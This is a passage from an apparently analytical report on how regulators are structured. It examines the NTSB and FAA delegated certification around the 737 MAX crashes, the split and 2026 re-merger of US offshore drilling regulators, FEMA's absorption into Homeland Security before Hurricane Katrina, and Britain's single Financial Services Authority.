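After a cargo fire on a flight to Nashville in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers in holds of this kind. The FAA refused because it judged that the benefit would not justify the cost, and it did not require them until 1998. A regulator with no duty to promote aviation might have made the same decision, since nearly every safety rule involves weighing lives against money. But because the NTSB was a separate body and had made its recommendation publicly, anyone could find out after the crash that the FAA had rejected it.

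Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the new Transportation Department, which also contained the FAA, so crash investigators might have to blame another part of their own department. This problem became clear in 1972, when a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The pilots landed the plane, and the board recommended changes to the door's lock and the cabin floor. The FAA did not order the changes and let the manufacturer deal with the door through voluntary service notices. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 blew off near Paris, and 346 people died.

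Under the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, the NTSB left the Department of Transportation in April 1975. Congress said in the Act that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The board has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department and explain any refusal.

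If the NTSB could issue orders, it would have to weigh their cost, as the FAA does, and after the next accident it would be investigating its own decisions. Without that power, it can say that a rule was too weak without criticizing itself. But a sound recommendation can go unused for years, as the one about cargo holds did. The NTSB learns most from accidents, so it can't replace a regulator that checks a design before anyone flies in it.

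### How delegated certification works

Certifying an airliner means checking thousands of drawings, calculations and test results against the safety rules. The FAA has never employed enough engineers to do all of this, so for decades it has relied on delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a company's own staff make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has worked under a version called Organization Designation Authorization, where the FAA authorises a unit inside the company to do the checking.

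The company applies for a certificate and agrees with the FAA on which rules apply to the aircraft. It then writes certification plans, which explain how it will prove that the design meets each rule, such as by a flight test or a calculation. The FAA keeps some of these plans for its own engineers and hands the rest to the company's unit. Boeing's design engineers carry out the tests and analyses. Other Boeing employees, whom the FAA calls authorized representatives, review the results and sign a finding that the design complies. That signature has the same force as an FAA engineer's. The FAA still issues the final certificate, and only the FAA can grant an exemption or write special conditions for a novel feature.

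Authorized representatives are employees of the company whose product they check, unlike the licensed private auditors that some AI bills propose. Boeing pays its representatives and decides whether to promote them. Under the older system the FAA picked individual engineers, who dealt directly with its staff, but the newer one placed them under managers in Boeing's unit. For delegated work, the FAA mostly sees the initial plan, a final summary and any work its audits select in between. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than fifty. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

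Delegation lets the FAA rely on Boeing's engineers, who know the aircraft better than any outsider could, and save its own specialists for whatever is new or dangerous. But the FAA depends on the company for much of the information it needs to identify what is new or dangerous.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software acted on a reading from one of two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

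On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed all 157 people aboard.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing never classified the MCAS software as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have drawn closer attention from the FAA. According to a company email from June 2013, an authorized representative agreed to a plan to avoid extra certification work and pilot training by describing MCAS as part of an existing function. In 2016 a representative raised concerns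 that MCAS might activate repeatedly or act on bad sensor data, both of which happened in the crashes. Colleagues dismissed these concerns or did not look into them properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and that the pilot found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to report the test. Boeing had meanwhile changed MCAS to work at lower speeds and to move the stabilizer, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, about four times as far each time it activated. The inspector general found that the FAA's test pilots knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements did not.

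Some of the failures were the FAA's own. The committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing after the agency's specialists had concluded that a design was unsafe or broke the rules. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents did not expect the agency to address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry. Many believed that senior leaders cared too much about companies' business goals. By then, the FAA had operated for more than twenty years under a law that put safety first.

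The FAA also let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, even though its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In most cases of catastrophic risk, officials have no such estimate. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the system that moves the stabilizer, and Boeing was rewriting the software. Officials may have thought the reminder would prevent another crash for a few months, but they had little evidence of how pilots would react to a failure that the Lion Air crew could not control. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

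The committee, whose Democratic staff wrote the inquiry's report, applied the term "regulatory capture" to several different problems. The term fits managers who overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, but not an engineer who never received the new MCAS figures, because even a hostile regulator can't act on information it doesn't have. Boeing was also hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and would have been under any certification system. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that delegation was basically sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee saw that as a reason to change the regulations, since a compliant aircraft model had crashed twice in five months.

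### The certification law of 2020

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's unit and assign its own advisers to them. Unit members may speak directly to FAA staff, and a company supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Each provision addresses a specific failure in the MAX programme, and none concerns the FAA's duty to encourage aviation.

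The Act also created a panel of experts to examine safety culture at companies with delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that determine who loses work first in a downturn. Congress can protect an engineer's right to call the FAA, but it is much harder to stop that engineer from worrying about what the employer thinks.

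A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because Boeing's workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, so the new certification rules would not have caught it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that the FAA had dealt ineffectively with repeated problems at the factory. Since 2019 the FAA itself had issued the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them.

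### The Minerals Management Service

Oil companies must lease seabed from the Interior Department to drill in US federal waters, and pay a royalty on what they extract. The department created the Minerals Management Service after congressional hearings about inefficiency offshore. From 1982 the agency sold the leases, collected the money and regulated safety on the rigs. Its leasing and revenue operations, unlike its safety work, did better when companies drilled more.

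On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling from the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed eleven workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, said that the offshore drilling regulator had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and that he would divide it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) took this decision to mean that the government thought separate agencies would have made the spill less likely.

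Salazar ordered the split in May 2010, before the independent commission appointed by President Obama reported in January 2011. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by the campaign group NRDC, wrongly attributes the split to the commission's recommendation. The commission traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which had cemented the well, and by Transocean, which owned the rig. It thought these mistakes cast doubt on safety practices throughout the industry.

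It also severely criticized the regulator. The agency's budget and expertise had not kept up as companies moved into deeper water, and its leaders had treated revenue as the main goal. The rig's crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed, and no federal rule required such a test or explained how to run one. When BP asked to place a cement plug unusually deep in the well, the agency approved the change in less than ninety minutes.

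The commission wanted a safety authority inside the Interior Department, led by a technically qualified head serving a fixed term, so that a secretary who wanted more drilling could not easily remove them. Interior carried out only part of this. It moved revenue collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue in October 2010. A year later it divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which sold leases and reviewed environmental effects, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspected rigs and enforced the rules. The head of the safety bureau had no fixed term and reported to the same assistant secretary as the head of the leasing bureau.

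The split did not quickly produce a capable regulator. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau had made limited progress fixing old weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The bureau was still using some policies from before the disaster.

### Carrigan's comparison

Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) is the most direct attempt to find out whether combining missions causes regulatory failure. Carrigan compared how well a large set of US federal agencies achieved their goals. He divided them into three groups: "multiple-purpose regulators", which combined regulation with another important job, agencies that only regulated, and agencies with no significant regulatory role. The book also includes a history of the Minerals Management Service before the spill and a theoretical model.

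The multiple-purpose regulators generally did worse, by a margin Carrigan describes as both statistically and practically significant. Critics usually argue that employees with several goals are less sure how their own work contributes to them, and this explains part of the gap. But the gap remained when Carrigan controlled for this vagueness about goals, so something else also contributed.

Carrigan's explanation depends on the difference between goals and tasks. Two goals can conflict while the tasks behind them help each other. Selling a lease and preventing a blowout are different aims, but the geologist who values the oil and the engineer who reviews the well both need to know about the same rock. Agencies with conflicting goals tend to put the people who do these tasks in different offices or under different managers, which reduces the conflict but also stops them from sharing what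 they know. Splitting the agency has the same drawback, so Carrigan concludes that even conflicting missions can sometimes do better in one agency than in several. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, he adds that multiple priorities usually do the most harm when they conflict with a particular programme's targets, and suggests that reformers concentrate on those cases.

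This comparison cannot fully establish causation. Politicians may give several missions to agencies whose work is already difficult, and those agencies would perform badly under any structure. Still, the result weakens the assumption that dividing a poorly performing combined agency will improve its record.

The Minerals Management Service had separated some of its duties before 2010. Its revenue staff worked mainly in Lakewood, Colorado, under their own associate director, while most of its offshore staff worked on the Gulf of Mexico. Some of the agency's worst publicity came in 2008, when investigators reported that employees on the Colorado side had taken gifts from oil companies. Those employees sold the government's share of oil and did not inspect rigs.

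Carrigan also argues that a regulator with several missions does not inevitably neglect safety, because political and public pressure help decide which mission comes first. In the 2000s, much of that pressure favoured more domestic oil. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post that draws on an interview with Chris Oynes, who had run the agency's Gulf office, argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. A separate safety bureau would have depended on the same Congress for its budget.

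These arguments are more convincing about revenue than about leasing. The officials who arranged lease sales and those who supervised drilling worked in the same offshore programme under one associate director, so organisational separation did little to keep one job from influencing the other. There is also evidence of regulatory capture in the safety work. In May 2010 the department's inspector general reported that inspectors at an office in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

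### The offshore merger of 2026

On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order that ended the division between leasing and safety by merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest over money. The merger therefore reunites the two functions that had been closest together, while the revenue staff, who worked at a distance from them even before 2010, remain separate.

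The order gives two main reasons. The first is waste, because the bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems and often worked from the same buildings. Together they oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures and carried out about 12,000 inspections a year. The second is that reviews of the disaster had blamed "operational failures by companies and operators, not organizational deficiencies" in the old agency. The presidential commission did blame the companies for the blowout, but it also wanted a safety authority more independent than the old agency. The department points out that the stricter drilling rules it adopted after 2010 remain in force. That is a better argument, because those rules apply whichever bureau enforces them, although the new bureau can propose to change them.

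Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that people who investigated the regulator after the spill have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight. Democratic members of Congress asked the GAO to examine the merger. They objected that the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20% while giving the merged bureau more work in leasing seabed minerals (Office of Rep. Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The cut may matter more than the merger, because the commission faulted the old agency largely for having too few people with the right training, and a smaller inspectorate would have the same problem however the agency is organized.

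Because Salazar had divided the agency by order and Congress never passed a law to establish the two bureaus, Burgum could reverse the division on his own. Only a new law could undo the 1974 split of the nuclear agency. Offshore drilling has now gone through, in 44 years, the full cycle Carrigan had warned of, in which governments create regulators with several purposes, break them up after a failure and later create them again.

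The order gives the new bureau's director nine months to finish its structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections. How much of the separation survives will depend on those lines of authority, for example on whether an inspector who wants to stop a well has to persuade a manager who is also responsible for leasing. On 3 August, before those lines were settled, the department used the bureau to propose changes to the regulations for exploratory drilling in the Arctic as part of the president's policy of "American Energy Dominance", as Oil & Gas Online reported in *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*.

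## The Federal Emergency Management Agency: extreme threats, ordinary disasters and a merger

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's help before and after disasters. It has no industry to promote, so it hardly faces the conflict of duties that troubled the nuclear and offshore regulators. Its history is mainly about how it set priorities. FEMA twice shifted its attention from yearly storms and floods to an extreme threat, first nuclear war and then terrorism, and each time a large hurricane overwhelmed it. The second shift came with a merger into a much bigger department, so FEMA's history also shows what such a merger can do to an agency's older work.

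President Carter created FEMA in 1979 to combine civil defence and disaster relief. It was responsible for everything from floods to nuclear attack, but in its early years it concentrated on preparing for nuclear war, according to *Federal Emergency Management Agency*, part of the Clinton administration's 1993 review of government. Officials began to rethink that focus after 1989, when relations with the Soviet Union improved and several natural disasters struck the United States.

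### Hurricane Andrew and the recovery under Witt

FEMA dealt with many small disasters every year without attracting much attention, but its response to Hurricane Hugo in 1989 drew heavy criticism. In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and caused about $44 billion of damage in 2005 dollars, more than any earlier U.S. disaster on record. Officials at first assumed that the storm had spared the most heavily populated areas, which delayed help. GAO's *Disaster Management* (1993) found that the federal response plan did not provide for a full survey of the damage and victims' needs. It also concluded that FEMA needed a unit whose main job was to plan for and respond to catastrophes.

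*Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), by the National Academy of Public Administration, a body of experts on how government works, was harsher, calling FEMA "a patient in triage" that the president and Congress must either treat or let die. It blamed neglect by both, a patchwork of laws, irregular funding and political appointees of uneven quality. The academy wanted fewer political appointees and more career staff in senior posts, and suggested abolishing FEMA if the main reforms proved impossible. These findings make it hard to blame the agency's failure in Florida entirely on nuclear planning, because an agency with weak leaders and erratic funding might have failed there whatever it had spent the 1980s preparing for.

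President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run the emergency services office in Arkansas, and gave him cabinet rank in 1996. A study published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government compared FEMA's work after Hugo and Andrew with its work after later disasters, such as the Northridge earthquake of 1994. It presented FEMA as an example of how to turn round a troubled agency and gave much of the credit to senior officials with experience of emergencies. Witt reorganised FEMA internally, but it remained a small stand-alone agency, so the recovery is good evidence that leadership matters. It does not show that FEMA was ready for a catastrophe, because no hurricane as costly as Andrew struck while Witt was in charge.

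### One set of capabilities for every disaster

Under the all-hazards method, planners build one set of capabilities for every kind of disaster. Whatever the cause, officials have to evacuate, shelter and feed people, and keep their own radios working. Emergency managers divide the job into four phases: mitigation (reducing the damage a disaster could do), preparedness, response and recovery. They usually want one organization to handle all four, so that the people who respond to a disaster also help plan for it.

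By 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had absorbed FEMA, had written 15 disaster scenarios, only two of them natural, and listed 36 capabilities that local responders would need. GAO concluded that year that 30 of the 36 applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) points out that an attack with a chemical or nuclear weapon also calls for protective gear, specialist assessments and a criminal investigation.

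The method eases the problem of competing goals that Biber described, because staff use frequent disasters to practise the skills they will need for rare ones. But it prepares an agency better for different kinds of disaster than for much larger ones. Several of FEMA's field commanders told Senate investigators in 2005 that the agency could handle small and medium disasters but was not organised for very large ones. A team that has run a shelter for 500 people knows what to do for 50,000, but it may not have the buses, beds or staff.

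### What FEMA lost in the merger

In March 2001 a commission on national security recommended a new homeland security agency with FEMA at its core. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress created a much larger department through the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which combined 22 agencies and nearly 250,000 employees. FEMA had about 2,500 permanent staff, roughly 1% of the total.

FEMA first lost its direct access to the president. Its director had reported to him, but from 2003 the head of FEMA was an under secretary who reported to the secretary of homeland security. Michael Brown, who held the post from early 2003, needed the department's approval before his budget requests could reach the White House. For fiscal year 2004 FEMA asked for $100 million to plan for catastrophes, and for 2005 it asked for $80 million to improve its response teams and $20 million to plan emergency housing.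 The department refused all three requests.

Officials disagreed about how much money FEMA lost. Brown testified that charges by the department had taken $77.9 million in three years and cut FEMA's discretionary budget by 14.8%, while the department's chief financial officer conceded $25 million. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House committee's report on Katrina, reproduces an itemised list from the department that shows about $170 million leaving FEMA in fiscal years 2003 and 2004. Of this, $82 million paid for audits and preparedness work that had moved to other offices, and $31 million was left over from 2002. The remaining $57 million or so went mostly on setting up and managing the department, though FEMA got some shared services in return.

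FEMA also lost staff. In 2003, 448 of its posts moved to other parts of the department. By August 2005 about 500 jobs were vacant, and eight of the ten regional directors were serving temporarily. The national teams that FEMA sends to take charge at a disaster had shrunk from at least 125 members each to about 25, and from 2004 they had no money for exercises. The merger did not cause all of this. Many experienced staff were reaching retirement age, and the inspector general found that FEMA had been short of staff for years, although vacancies had increased since it joined the department. The size of the increase is unknown because FEMA kept no reliable record of vacant posts until January 2005.

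The largest change was to grants, which FEMA had used to influence how states trained and planned for disasters. In January 2004 the secretary, Tom Ridge, moved many of them to the department's Office for Domestic Preparedness, which had come from the Justice Department and specialised in terrorism. Brown objected that separating preparation from response would damage both. In fiscal year 2005 nearly three-quarters of the department's grants to state and local responders came from programmes explicitly about terrorism. The Gulf Coast region had experienced 91 federally declared disasters and emergencies over the previous ten years, all from natural causes.

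Terry Ebbert, the head of homeland security for New Orleans, applied for money to buy cheap aluminium boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Officials turned him down. The department replied to such complaints that cities could buy anything that would also be useful in a terrorist attack, and that in 2004 its grants had paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, mostly radios. That was true, but cities still had to justify each purchase as preparation for terrorism, the less likely danger. Alabama held about 50 emergency exercises a year, and its officials said that the funding rules forced them to include a terrorist threat in almost every one.

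### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and the levees protecting New Orleans failed. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic necessities for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). FEMA sent more aid than it had in any earlier disaster, but it could not find enough trained people or keep track of its supplies. The team it sent to New Orleans was newly formed, had never trained together and lacked equipment.

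The merger contributed directly to some of the confusion. The Homeland Security Act had told FEMA to combine the government's emergency plans into one. The department instead gave the job to the Transportation Security Administration, the agency that screens airline passengers, which hired a contractor to write the draft. After local responders objected to the draft, the secretary's staff took over. The final plan, issued in December 2004, created new posts and committees that FEMA was still adjusting to when Katrina hit. The inspector general found that this significantly slowed FEMA's first response.

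*A Failure of Initiative* traces the failure to the separation of preparedness from FEMA, the loss of experienced staff and the state of the response teams, which made a poor performance "all but inevitable". In *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, the Senate committee disagreed about the merger. It found no evidence that joining the department was itself the problem, and blamed mistakes the department's leaders made afterwards, including the transfer of preparedness. But only the merger had given a homeland security secretary the power to make that transfer. While FEMA was independent, preparedness could have been taken from it only if its director had lost an argument before the president or Congress.

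The Senate committee also blamed FEMA's own leaders. Before joining FEMA as its lawyer in 2001, Brown had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association. Only one member of his front-office staff had worked in emergency management before joining FEMA, and several had come from political campaigns. In June 2004 senior field officers warned Brown in writing that the national teams were unprepared, but nothing changed. Brown said he could not get the money and had repeatedly warned the White House. The committee could not check this because the White House withheld the information.

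The merger helps explain how Brown came to lead FEMA, but not why he was there, since he had arrived two years earlier. The Senate had confirmed him only as deputy director. The White House promoted him without a new vote, relying on a clause in the Homeland Security Act about officials who moved to the new department, but the Senate committee disputed that reading of the law. Witt's success suggests that a better leader would have done more with the same agency, though Witt did not have to ask a department for money or lose grant programmes to it.

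### How a merger can shrink older duties

*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) offers a theory of why older work suffers when agencies merge. An agency enters the new department with all its legal duties intact, then receives additional ones, in this case for homeland security, without a matching increase in its budget. Its managers therefore have to take staff and money from the older work. The government thus cuts back on, say, environmental inspections without any member of Congress having to vote against an environmental law.

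Cohen and colleagues also use the theory to explain why President Bush at first opposed a new department and then proposed one far bigger than anyone else had suggested. They argue that he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a major fight in Congress, but mainly because a large merger would weaken domestic programmes he did not favour. They point out that the White House pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides warned of security risks, and that many participants understood the threat to agencies' older duties. The White House also promised that the merger would cost nothing extra, and considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration.

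This evidence is stronger on the effects of the merger than on the president's motives. Leaders often promote reorganizations by promising no extra cost, and officials who believed in coordination might also have wanted nuclear plants and airports in the department. Cohen and colleagues concede that historians will have to settle how far the White House planned to weaken the older duties. But new duties on a fixed budget will take resources from old ones, whatever anyone intended.

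The Coast Guard is a good test because it moved into the department whole and kept its duties for marine safety and the environment. Cuéllar reports in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that shifting budgets, new missions and the reorganization itself constrained its regulatory work. Some legislators from both parties had foreseen this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out. Its experience fits the theory, but the attacks of 2001 would have drawn ships and crews into guarding ports even if the Coast Guard had stayed in its old department. Separating the two causes would require a comparison with a similar agency that took on new security work without changing departments.

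FEMA fits the theory only in part. Its work on natural disasters suffered even though Congress did not repeal its responsibility for them. But the 2002 Act itself had placed some terrorism preparedness outside FEMA, although the president had proposed putting all of it there. Funding for ordinary hazards also continued. The department's grants for all hazards were $918 million in fiscal year 2003 and $960 million in 2005, and Louisiana's main emergency management grant grew from $4.0 million in 2000 to $5.8 million in 2005. However, FEMA lost control over how states used such grants, and it lost much of its regular contact with the officials who received them. Bruce Baughman, who ran Alabama's emergency agency, said that states now saw FEMA's staff only when a disaster struck.

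### The case for keeping FEMA in the department

Defenders of the merger argue that one department can send more help than one small agency. Under the federal plan before the merger, FEMA led two of the twelve support functions, such as search and rescue. Under the new plan, the department led or coordinated at least eight of fifteen. It could also lend its own employees to FEMA, and staff at its operations centre watched for emergencies of every kind and shared what they learned. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security scholar at George Washington University, told the Senate committee that local responders could not be expected to use one system for "bad weather" and another for "bad people".

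A single department also makes one person, the secretary, answerable for how well preparation and response fit together, with the authority to fix any problems. Michael Chertoff, who succeeded Ridge in 2005, used this reasoning when he announced that he would move FEMA's remaining preparedness work to a new directorate that would plan for all hazards. National associations of fire chiefs supported him, and state emergency managers opposed him. The change took effect in October 2005, too late to affect the response to Katrina.

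The department's own figures show a limit to the argument about coordination. FEMA assigned tasks to 57 federal bodies during Katrina, and only 14 of them belonged to the department. FEMA therefore still had to coordinate most of its helpers, including the armed forces, across departmental lines. The argument about accountability depends on who is secretary, because a secretary who cares mostly about terrorism can shift the whole system toward it at once.

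The merger may have helped by reducing Congress's influence over disaster spending. *The Political Economy of FEMA* found that states with members on the congressional committees overseeing FEMA received more disaster money before the merger, but that this advantage disappeared between the merger and Katrina. States that mattered politically to the president still got more disaster declarations. The period was short, but the result suggests that moving an agency can break up its relationships with particular politicians, including relationships that served the public badly.

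### The reform law of 2006

The leaders of the Senate inquiry, Susan Collins and Joe Lieberman, wanted to replace FEMA with a new authority, still inside the department, whose head would have direct access to the president during disasters (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*). Congress kept FEMA and its name. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, passed in October 2006, gave the agency some new missions and restored others it had lost (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina*). Preparedness and the main grant programmes returned to FEMA.

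The Act also tried to prevent a repeat by making FEMA a distinct body within the department and barring the secretary from substantially reducing its functions without a new law. The administrator must have emergency management experience and at least five years as an executive. The administrator also advises the president directly on emergencies and may join the cabinet during a disaster. These rules address the Senate committee's complaints about both Brown and the secretaries, but the president can still dismiss a qualified administrator for any reason.

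### Proposals to free, shrink or reorganize FEMA

President Trump removed FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, in May 2025, a day after Hamilton told a House committee that the country should not eliminate the agency. Trump later nominated him to lead it permanently. Frank (2026) reports in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* that Hamilton took office on 10 August 2026 as the first Senate-confirmed administrator of Trump's second term.

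A bill from the senior Republican and Democrat on the House transportation committee, Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, would make FEMA independent of the Department of Homeland Security again and simplify disaster aid (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). The committee approved the bill in 2025 and held another hearing in July 2026, but the full House had not voted on it by then (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). The Senate was trying instead to change the agency from within (Sowers, 2026, *FEMA reform pushed by committee chair*).

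A panel appointed by Trump wants to leave more disaster work to states and local governments. According to one analysis, which CBS News reported in *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*, the plan would make it harder for survivors to get help. Separating FEMA from the department would not settle how much the federal government should do. In 2001, when FEMA was still independent, its director, Joe Allbaugh, told Congress that federal disaster aid might have become "an oversized entitlement program".

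The case for relying on states depends on their capabilities, which have varied widely. Florida needed much less federal help after Hurricane Wilma in 2005 than North Carolina had needed after Isabel, a weaker storm, in 2003. When independent assessors examined 35 states and territories in the years around Katrina, only two fully met the standards for emergency management. States may have improved since, but a smaller FEMA would need a current assessment of them before deciding what to stop doing. Hamilton told a House subcommittee on 19 November 2026 that "stronger states" were central to the president's vision and that he wanted major changes, but he gave no details (News From The States, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*, 2026).

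FEMA twice shifted its focus towards extreme threats, but everyday work can also crowd out attention to rare dangers, as it did at Britain's former financial regulator.

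## Britain's Financial Services Authority: one regulator divided into two

From 2001 to 2013, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated nearly all of British finance. It handled both conduct regulation, which aims to make firms treat customers fairly and trade honestly, and prudential regulation, which aims to keep banks and insurers solvent. Prudential supervisors mainly require firms to hold enough capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash, or assets that can be sold quickly). A regulator receives complaints about unfair selling every week, while a large bank may go a century without failing.

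### Why Britain merged its regulators

Before 1997 the Bank of England supervised banks, a government department supervised insurers, and several self-regulatory bodies policed investment firms under the Securities and Investments Board. These industries had begun to merge. Barings, a merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 because of problems in its securities arm. Divided supervision made it hard for any one regulator to see the risks of such a group as a whole.

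Gordon Brown, the new Labour government's finance minister, announced a single financial regulator on 20 May 1997. According to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, he argued that the distinctions between banks, securities firms and insurers were blurring, and said that a bank might have to report to five regulators. He argued that one body would cost less and supervise better. He had just given the Bank of England control of interest rates. He now moved banking supervision from the Bank to the Securities and Investments Board, which was renamed the FSA that October.

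Taylor (2000), in *Financial Services and Markets Act*, adds that a pensions scandal helped motivate the reform and shaped the FSA's priorities. Between 1988 and 1995 companies sold about eight million personal pensions, some to people whom salesmen had persuaded to leave better employer schemes. A 1993 report suggested that up to 1.5 million sales had been improper and that compensation would cost £4 billion, though the eventual bill may have been at least double that. Labour blamed the self-regulatory bodies, whose boards the industry dominated. The FSA therefore started with a huge conduct scandal to clear up. The law gave it four objectives: market confidence, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. Parliament did not add financial stability until 2010.

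Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, had proposed a different design in his 1995 pamphlet *Twin Peaks*. He agreed that regulators should stop dividing the work by industry, but wanted to divide it by purpose. A Financial Stability Commission would oversee the soundness of banks, insurers and other important firms, and a Consumer Protection Commission would police how all firms treated their customers. Each would have one clear aim, and disputes between the two aims would become public instead of being settled quietly inside one agency. Taylor later compared prudential supervisors to doctors, who want to cure a sick bank discreetly, and conduct regulators to detectives, who want to catch and punish wrongdoers. Australia adopted a similar plan in 1998.

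The case for a single body was also strong. Clive Briault, an FSA official who later ran the division responsible for the big retail banks, argued in 1999 and 2002 that a regulator covering both jobs could match its supervision to the way financial groups worked. Both jobs also need some of the same information. For example, a bank that pushes loans on people who cannot repay them is mistreating its customers and endangering itself.

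### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that raised much of its money from other financial institutions rather than savers. When those institutions stopped lending in the summer of 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help. In September, depositors queued to withdraw their savings in Britain's first bank run since the nineteenth century. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

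The FSA's internal auditors then examined how the agency had supervised the bank, and *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports their findings. Between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings, the FSA's term for its regular supervisory meetings. None took place in 2005 and only one in 2006. Five of the eight were on a single day, and two were phone calls. Until February 2007 the bank belonged to departments that dealt mainly with insurers, and three successive heads of department were responsible for it. The FSA's internal risk panels did not require any financial analysis of the bank, so they could not see how unusual its funding was.

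This is only weak evidence that conduct work had displaced prudential work. The auditors found that Northern Rock was an extreme case and that the FSA supervised other large firms more closely. The agency had failed to meet its own standards in supervising one bank, and better management might have prevented that without a change of structure. The FSA's board also said that proper supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome, according to the press release that Mondo Visione republished as *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The board had an obvious interest in saying so, but the FSA's liquidity rules were so weak that a diligent supervisor might have found nothing to enforce.

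### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) is better evidence, because its supervisors mostly did what their managers expected. In October 2007 RBS led a group of banks that bought ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank. RBS's board had approved the bid after receiving little private information about ABN AMRO beyond "two lever arch folders and a CD". A year later RBS could no longer fund itself, and the government put in £45.5 billion to save it.

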